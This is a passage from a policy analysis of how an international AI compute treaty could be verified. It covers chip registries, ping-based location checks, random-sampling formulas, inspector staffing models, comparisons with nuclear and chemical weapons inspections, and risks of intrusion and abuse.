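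Article VI of the MIRI draft takes the same approach and also covers the factories that make high-bandwidth memory. If monitors can't track the chips from a plant, the plant must stop making them. Scher and colleagues think that only two or three plants run the TSMC process used for most AI chips, so monitoring the factories looks manageable, although China has a growing supply chain of its own. Tracking the chips after they leave the factory is more work. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes the traditional method, which was expensive and open to abuse. Employees watched a production run and accompanied the crates to their destination.

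### Location checks

Once a chip is in use, someone has to confirm that it is still at its registered location. Feldgoise and two colleagues compared five ways to check: visits by inspectors, chips sent in by mail, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only visits and ping-based geolocation met all four of their criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

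In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up. Using several servers in different places narrows the location further.

In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, visits never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. But that result applies to smuggling across borders. A ping may show that a chip is in the wrong country, but it is much too coarse to show whether 50 chips are in one room or spread over a city. Under a treaty with a threshold of 16 H100e, that difference determines whether the owner is breaking the rules.

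The check also relies on a secret key stored in the chip. Scher and Thiergart point out that if someone extracts the key, another device can answer in the chip's place. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware instead. Their method recognised GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

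Some tracking already happens. US authorities have secretly put location devices in selected shipments of advanced chips, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country they are in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia wouldn't say whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

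The US Congress is considering a broader requirement in the Chip Security Act. Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirement, but Nvidia's industry association called it "potentially infeasible" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). In mid-November, lawmakers were still negotiating the bill as part of the annual defence act.

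Even if it passes, the bill would be only a partial model for a treaty. It covers exported chips, but about 72% of AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blogger's reading of the committee version, notes that the bill lets the government choose among several methods, including "periodic" audits that need not be random. An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips before they arrive.

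### Chips that report their own use

A registry of locations doesn't show what the chips are doing. On-chip reporting would, but it is much less advanced. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the H100 already has counters for the operations it performs. But Nvidia designed them for debugging, and an owner could tamper with them through the chip's firmware (its built-in software).

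One proposal would spread 10,000 small security blocks, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, across each chip to stop it once it had used up a licensed amount of computing. Together, the blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. Nobody has a working prototype. Development is estimated to take 18 months to four years, and the new chips would take about four more years to spread, for a total of about five and a half to eight years. Over the same period, algorithmic progress at the threefold rate could bring a threshold of 10,000 H100e down to about 16.

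| Part of the system | State in late 2026 | Use on chips already sold |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors reading serial numbers | Available | Yes, once someone has found the chips |
| Sales records | Available from sellers | Yes, but they show the buyer rather than the current location |
| Ping-based location checks | Technically feasible, not yet required | Possible with new firmware, if owners install it |
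| Network taps and power sensors | Still in development | Possible to add from outside |
| Secure on-chip metering | Research, no prototypes | Unlikely |

Baker and colleagues consider external devices the best way to monitor hardware that lacks built-in security. A network tap would record the data passing between chips, and a power sensor would help estimate how much computing they had done. Both could probably be evaded until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart suggest a simpler device that would strictly limit the data entering or leaving a group of chips. The limit would leave enough bandwidth for a finished model to answer questions, but too little for the chips to join a large training run elsewhere. The device needs only small changes to existing technology, though inspectors would need physical access to install and monitor it.

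### What a registry can't do for older chips

A factory registry can't track chips that left the factory before it started. If one started at the end of 2026 and production then stayed constant, 62% of the stock a year later would still predate the registry. After three years, the share would be about a third, assuming chips last five years.

Older chips have to enter the registry through declarations, sales records and searches. Scher and colleagues rate sales records as very useful to a government looking for clusters of 1,000 H100e or more on its own territory, but only somewhat useful when the threshold is 100 or 16. Chips can change hands several times, and a record of the first sale doesn't show where they went next.

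New firmware could make some older chips report their location, but their owners would have to install it. Scher and colleagues propose including it in important security updates. This might get ordinary businesses to install it, but a government running a secret project would skip the update.

The MIRI draft also leaves a deliberate gap by not requiring owners to register single chips outside a covered cluster. The notes to the version on the website If Anyone Builds It give as reasons that few such chips should remain unaccounted for once countries have listed all their clusters, and that whistleblowers could help find new ones. The first reason is doubtful while one to two million H100e have no publicly known owner.

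Shavit recognised in 2023 that unmonitored older chips set a lower limit on the size of the training runs a system can reliably detect. For example, a registry of new chips would not reveal a hidden cluster of 10,000 older H100s, which could reach the MIRI draft's cap in about three days.

### Shavit's random checks

Inspectors don't have to examine every registered chip. A large training run uses thousands of chips at once, and under Shavit's proposal, inspectors need to catch only one of them to detect the run.

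Under this scheme, each chip's firmware saves a snapshot of part of the model in the chip's memory at random times, on average once every ten days. It also stores a short code computed from the snapshot, so that inspectors can tell if the owner changes the snapshot later. The owner keeps a full record of every training run. Inspectors pick chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and check that each snapshot matches the owner's records. If an owner trained a banned model, a snapshot from any of the chips involved could prove it.

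The number of checks follows from the chance of missing all those chips:

checks per period = log(1 − *p*) ÷ log(1 − *share* × *s*)

This is Shavit's equation for a run that lasts exactly one inspection period. Here *p* is the desired probability of catching the run, *share* is the proportion of all chips that took part in it, and *s* is the chance that one of those chips saved a snapshot during the period.

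Suppose the world has 10 million H100s and a run uses 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP in 30 days. At full speed, that takes about 3,800 chips, or 0.038% of the total, and each of them has a 95% chance of having saved a snapshot. Inspectors would need about 6,300 checks a month, or 77,000 a year, to have a 90% chance of catching the run. The next table gives Shavit's figures for other sizes and scales them to a stock of 50 million H100e.

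| Training run to catch (FLOP) | Checks a year, 10 million H100s | Checks a year, 50 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 | 2.4 million | 12 million |
| 2.6 × 10^24 | 299,000 | 1.5 million |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 77,200 | 386,000 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 6,020 | 30,000 |
| 1.3 × 10^28 | 58 | 290 |

Shavit's best-known estimate assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a training run of 10^25 FLOP would then take about 232,000 checks a year and roughly 232 inspectors. Those chips equal 30 million H100e, which was meant to represent several years of growth, but the real stock passed that level during 2026. With 50 million H100e, catching a run of the same size would take about 380,000 checks a year, and catching one of 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's cap, would take 3.8 million.

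The calculation is conservative in assuming that the violator uses every chip at full speed, since a real run would need more chips and be easier to catch. But Shavit guarantees detection only for runs that reach twice the limit, because snapshots taken before a run passes the limit aren't evidence of a violation. The scheme also needs firmware that today's chips don't have. And it needs a reliable way to tell genuine training records from forged ones, which Shavit left as an open problem.

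### A simpler formula

A more basic version works without snapshots if an inspector can recognise a violating chip on sight, for instance because it is missing from its registered place. Suppose *v* of the world's *N* registered chips are in violation, and inspectors check *n* chips at random. Each violating chip escapes with probability 1 − *n*/*N*, so all of them escape with probability of about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*v*. Setting this equal to 1 − *p* and solving for *n* gives:

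*n* = *N*[1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*v*)]

The table uses a 95% chance of finding at least one violating chip. The 20 million chips are the stock at the end of 2025, and the 35 million are the projection for a year later.

| Violating chips (*v*) | Checks with 20 million chips | Checks with 35 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 600 | 1,050 |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 10,500 |
| 1,000 | 60,000 | 105,000 |
| 100 | 590,000 | 1.03 million |
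| 16 | 3.4 million | 6 million |

Except at the smallest sizes, the number of checks is very close to 3*N*/*v*, or three times the stock divided by the size of the violation. For a 99% chance of detection, the multiplier is 4.6 instead of 3. Doubling the world's stock of chips or halving the threshold doubles the work. The same ratio of stock to threshold limits how many facilities can exist, so if the stock grew 2.5-fold and the threshold fell to a third each year, both the work and that limit would grow about 7.5-fold annually.

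Faster chips increase the sampling needed, because the formula uses the number of physical chips while treaties set thresholds in H100e. Seven Blackwells are enough to exceed a 16 H100e threshold. To detect a seven-chip violation among 35 million chips, inspectors would have to check about 12 million, a third of the total.

These figures are for a single round. To notice a violation within a month, inspectors would have to repeat the round every month, so the 6,000 checks for *v* = 10,000 become 72,000 a year. The figures also assume that inspectors reliably recognise a violating chip when they examine one. If they recognise only half, they need about twice as many checks.

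Sampling reduces travel less than it reduces the number of chips checked. With 20 million chips and a threshold of 10,000, inspectors check about one chip in 3,300, so a cluster of 35 chips has only a 1% chance of a visit. At a threshold of 16, they check 17% of all chips and would almost certainly visit that cluster, so they would have to travel to nearly every small site. Consolidation would solve this problem, because thousands of the sampled chips could be in the same building.

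### Chips outside the sample

The formula applies only if the violating chips are on the list that inspectors sample from. If a government has 10,000 chips that were never registered, inspectors cannot select any of them, however many checks they make.

Sampling can still expose chips that disappear after registration. If an owner secretly sells 10,000 registered chips, they remain on the list, and about 6,000 random checks among 20 million chips would probably turn up at least one that the owner can't produce. The owner could show a substitute, but its serial number wouldn't match unless someone had forged it. Shavit would use the same random checks to keep the directory accurate.

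This protection is strongest for chips that monitors have followed since they left the factory and weakest for chips sold earlier, especially those whose owners aren't publicly known.

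## How large a monitoring staff would the counts require?

Monitoring only the sites above 100,000 H100e would take roughly 100 to 1,000 inspectors today. Monitoring every site above 16 H100e would take at least 5,000, and up to a million if inspectors stayed at each site around the clock. These totals come from the simple model below, because the published proposals describe inspectors' duties in much more detail than the number of inspectors needed.

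### Published estimates

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues gives neither a headcount nor a budget. It lists seven divisions for the treaty's technical body, from chip tracking to legal affairs. The members of the treaty's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would pay for the body. Koopmanschap and Barten expect costs to rise as the threshold falls, but don't estimate what enforcement would cost.

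The closest published estimate is Shavit's from 2023, of 232 inspectors who each check 1,000 chips a year. At the same pace, catching a training run of 10^25 FLOP in a stock of 50 million H100e would take about 380 inspectors, and catching one of 10^24 would take 3,800. These figures include only the people who examine sampled chips.

The main published cost figure is for technology. According to the United Nations brief, experts disagree on what it would take to build verification that rival states could trust into AI hardware. Optimists expect to spend tens of millions of dollars and reach production at scale in two years, while pessimists think it can't be done, so the estimates don't help in setting a budget.

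Estimates of how long installation would take are more useful. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states couldn't verify rules on data center computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. One scheme they describe would need special-purpose verification devices in data centers and a separate data center that both sides trust to run the checks. They assume difficult conditions, including training spread over many small sites and military users with secrets to protect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop secure on-chip controls. They think retrofitting existing chips could then take one or two years if monitors already know where the chips are.

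Until then, people would have to do most of the monitoring. Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could start counting chips and setting up cameras immediately if countries let them in. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start with little preparation. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, all but Aguirre's include on-site inspectors.

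### What the MIRI draft asks of inspectors

Article VII requires countries to accept continuous on-site verification at every declared cluster. Scher and colleagues would give inspectors ongoing physical access at first, and rely more on remote monitoring once the technology is secure. The draft also allows cameras, power and network measurements, and rerunning declared work to check that the owner described it correctly. If these measures don't give enough assurance, the owner must switch the chips off, and inspectors or approved devices must confirm that they stay off.

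Other articles add to the workload. Before a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP can start, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in person and in writing. Watching chip transfers and auditing high-risk research organisations would take more staff.

Challenge inspections are for suspected sites that nobody has declared. A country must grant access within 24 hours of the Executive Council's request, and officials may search people and vehicles leaving in the meantime. Both the inspected country and the country that asked for the inspection must approve the team. Each country can face at most 20 such inspections a year.

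That limit keeps the staff for challenge inspections small, but it also makes the inspections too few to serve as a general search. In the earlier example of a country with 4,300 suspect buildings, visiting them all at 20 a year would take 215 years. About 130 domestic inspectors could visit them all in one year if each visit took two people three days. The Council must also approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory, although a refusal would look suspicious.

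Each country would run its own verification effort alongside the technical body, which must pass on everything it learns. Scher and colleagues consider this duplication necessary because neither government would rely on anyone else's analysis. Three organisations might therefore employ people to study the same records.

### A staffing model

A year has 8,760 hours, and a full-time employee works about 1,750 of them after holidays, illness and training. Keeping one post staffed around the clock therefore takes five people. A site with two posts, perhaps one for an American inspector and one for a Chinese inspector, would need ten. At that rate, 100 sites would need 1,000 inspectors, and 2,000 sites would need 20,000.

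Smaller sites may not need permanent inspectors, because they would take longer to complete a forbidden training run. At the 16-bit rate and 40% utilisation, the run would take about a month at a site with 1,000 H100e if the limit is 10^24 FLOP, 10,000 if it is 10^25, and a million if it is 10^27. The cheaper version of the model places permanent inspectors only at sites above those sizes and has the rest visited four times a year on average. Sites just below the threshold would need monthly visits, while one or two a year could be enough for the smallest.

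Each visit takes two inspectors three days, including travel and the report. At four visits a year, each site takes 24 working days of inspectors' time, so an inspector with 200 days available can cover about eight sites. For sites above 100,000 H100e, the model assumes a team of 20 people for each visit.

The table applies both versions to the earlier site counts. Each row pairs a hardware threshold with a FLOP limit from the same proposal. The top row uses Aguirre's upper limits, the middle row uses his lower ones, and the bottom row uses the MIRI draft's.

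| Hardware threshold and FLOP limit | Sites now | Inspectors, with posts at every site | Inspectors, with posts and visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e, 10^27 | 50–110 | 500–1,100 | 80–150 |
| 1,000 H100e, 10^25 | 400–2,000 | 4,000–20,000 | 2,500–7,200 |
| 16 H100e, 10^24 | 10,000–110,000 | 100,000–1.1 million | 5,200–33,000 |

The top row drops sharply in the last column because only two known sites, Colossus 2 and Abilene, have more than a million H100e. In the middle row, almost all the inspectors in the last column work at the 250 to 700 sites above 10,000 H100e. Replacing permanent posts with visits saves the most staff in the bottom row, where a permanent post at every office with three servers would make no sense.

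Visits work only if inspectors can find out what the chips have done since the previous visit. Without reliable logs, an owner could finish a small banned run, delete the evidence and show the inspectors something harmless. The last column is therefore a minimum for today's hardware.

Consolidating small clusters would change the bottom row more than adjusting the visiting schedule in any way. If owners moved every cluster below 1,000 H100e into larger facilities, about 430 to 2,000 sites would remain. Keeping inspectors at all of them year-round would take 4,300 to 20,000 people, which is no more than visits would require without consolidation.

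The move itself would temporarily require extra staff. Sending two inspectors to each of 10,000 to 110,000 sites for one three-day visit would take 60,000 to 660,000 working days. Meeting the draft's 120-day deadline would require about 750 to 8,300 inspectors, and the two-year timetable in its appendix would require 150 to 1,700. Neither estimate includes the staff needed to watch owners pack and ship some 300,000 servers.

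Staffing two posts at every site above 10,000 H100e on the appendix's first day would take 2,500 to 7,000 people. Governments would have to recruit, vet and train them before the treaty took effect. Scher and colleagues list training among the preparations.

### How much the assumptions matter

The number of posts per site is the most arbitrary choice. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, places two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. Two people per site instead of ten would cut the permanent staff at sites above 100,000 H100e by four-fifths, to between 100 and 220, but cameras would have to cover nights and weekends.

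Two posts may also be too few at the largest sites. Abilene has about eight buildings, and one post in each would take 40 people. Since large campuses hold most of the world's computing capacity, a body that assigned staff by building would need considerably more people than the top row shows.

The model leaves out analysts, translators, lawyers and managers. Adding one of these staff for every two inspectors would make the organisation 50% larger. The model also assumes that the two countries share one visiting programme. If each insisted on its own visits, the number of visiting inspectors would double.

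Money probably wouldn't be the main obstacle. If an inspector costs $250,000 a year including travel and overheads, 1,000 would cost $250 million a year and 20,000 would cost $5 billion. The larger sum is about half a percent of what companies are spending on AI chips and data centers in 2026. Only round-the-clock posts at every site above 16 H100e would be expensive relative to that spending, at $25 billion to $275 billion a year.

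Finding suitable people looks harder. Guarding a door or reading serial numbers takes little specialist skill, but checking training code for unapproved techniques takes someone skilled enough to work at a leading AI company. Those companies have only about 5,000 technical staff in total. A treaty that halted large training runs would put some of them out of work, which might make them easier to recruit.

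Better technology could reduce the need for staff. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software trained on power use, network traffic and chip activity recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But it notes that nobody has systematically tested such software against owners who disguise their work. Even without disguise, the software would misclassify about 1 in 20 jobs, and a person might have to sort out each mistake.

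### After five years

The next table assumes that production stays at 30 million H100e a year, which triples the stock to 150 million in five years, and that the number of sites of each size also triples. One row shows what happens if algorithmic progress forces the drafters to cut both the hardware threshold and the FLOP limit by two-thirds every year.

| Hardware threshold at the start | Sites after five years | Inspectors, with posts at every site | Inspectors, with posts and visits |
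|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e, unchanged | 150–330 | 1,500–3,300 | 240–450 |
| 100,000 H100e, falling to about 400 | 2,200–13,000 | 22,000–130,000 | 9,000–33,000 |
| 1,000 H100e, unchanged | 1,200–6,000 | 12,000–60,000 | 7,600–21,000 |
| 16 H100e, unchanged | 30,000–330,000 | 300,000–3.3 million | 16,000–99,000 |

A treaty that began with about 100 inspectors and the highest threshold could need 9,000 to 33,000 inspectors five years later. Few organisations could grow that fast and still train their staff properly. A threshold that started at 1,000 H100e would fall to about 4 H100e, or two Blackwell chips. One that started at 16 H100e would fall well below a single H100, and no number of inspectors would be enough.

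Faster chip production would increase the staff needed even if the threshold stayed fixed. On the supply-limited path, the stock would be about 25 times as large after five years, and the same method gives 1,250 to 2,750 sites above 100,000 H100e. Permanent posts at all of them would require 12,500 to 27,500 people. The number of sites would probably be lower, since companies would put much of the new capacity into bigger campuses.

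### The comparison with nuclear and chemical inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, according to Scher and colleagues. That is about as many as the high estimate for AI sites above 10,000 H100e. The IAEA monitors these facilities partly with over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals that show whether anyone has opened a container or moved a device. On average, there are about two cameras and 33 seals per facility.

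Much of this would apply to a large data center. Inspectors could seal server racks, film the exits and compare the chips with a register, just as the IAEA compares nuclear material with a state's accounts. Both industries also depend on a few specialised suppliers. Taiwan, which makes most AI chips, isn't a party to the nuclear treaty but lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites under an agreement with the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

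The comparison is weaker on what inspectors have to establish. Missing uranium is a violation whatever its owner does with it, but an AI chip can run a banned job without leaving its registered rack. So besides counting the chips, someone has to check how their owners use them.

The IAEA's inspections also fall mainly on countries without nuclear weapons, while an AI body would have to do most of its work in the United States and China. The Cold War treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer precedent for rivals inspecting each other. START I led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let inspectors watch the gates of certain missile factories for 13 years and weigh and sometimes X-ray the vehicles coming out, but not enter the factories. Gate checks could stop chips from leaving a data center, but they wouldn't show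 what the chips were computing.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had an easier task in one way, because its list of production sites shrank as the work succeeded. Countries declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities, and inspectors have confirmed the destruction of most of them. A list of AI sites would keep growing for as long as chip production continued.

Nuclear inspections also took a long time to set up. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the IAEA's model inspection agreement dates from the early 1970s, more than a decade after the agency's founding. The paper treats inspections as a long-term goal and would limit them to the largest clusters. If an AI agency took as long, its inspection rules would be ready years after a threshold had fallen from 10,000 H100e to 16 H100e at the threefold rate.

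### Intrusion and abuse

Monitoring a few hundred large data centers would be reasonably comparable to nuclear safeguards. The owners are mostly big companies, the buildings are already guarded, and inspectors would rarely see private personal information. The main concern is trade secrets and customers' data. The MIRI draft tries to protect these by forbidding inspectors to remove storage devices or data from a training site, and by allowing more automated checks at military and intelligence facilities. Scher and colleagues admit that different rules for different sites could make the agreement look unfair.

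International inspectors couldn't by themselves find most of the clusters in tens of thousands of offices, laboratories and hospitals, so national authorities would have to. Scher and colleagues propose that these authorities examine sales and financial records, interview technicians, investigate suspected concealment and require owners to report their chips. Police might also pose as buyers or sellers of chips. Governments ordinarily use such powers against smugglers, but here they would apply to anyone who owned three servers. A government could also use them to raid a newspaper or an opposition group on the pretext of looking for chips.

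Baker and colleagues warn that verification without enough restraint could expose sensitive information, hold back innovation and centralise power. They would limit verification to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, and would require several parties to approve any enforcement through the hardware. The MIRI draft at least partly meets the approval requirement, since its Executive Council acts by consensus, but its threshold of 16 H100e is too low to limit verification to projects of that size.

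Scher and colleagues accept that a government could misuse centralised chips, monitored training and lists of researchers, but they argue that the current course is more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligent system that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. They also note that governments already inspect nuclear plants, control exports and conduct extensive surveillance. Narrow legal powers, control by several countries and transparency could limit abuse of any new authority.

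The reply is strong if such a system is likely soon and the treaty would prevent it. Someone who doubts either would see a certain loss of privacy for a speculative benefit. The reply also supports some monitoring better than it supports monitoring at 16 H100e, because the comparison with the current course doesn't show that the extra safety from watching small clusters is worth the extra policing.

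Critics also have good reason to worry that the body would become permanent. The draft has no end date, and Scher and colleagues say the halt might last decades. They suggest conditions for lifting it, such as years of success in making AI systems safe, but leave the details open. The countries would review the agreement every three years, but either the United States or China could block any amendment. The drafters want this veto to guard against pressure to weaken the rules, but it would also let either country keep rules that had become unnecessary.

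Leaving would also be difficult, because a country must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its covered clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Making the cap expire unless both powers renewed it would address the worry about permanence, but either power could then end it by refusing to sign.
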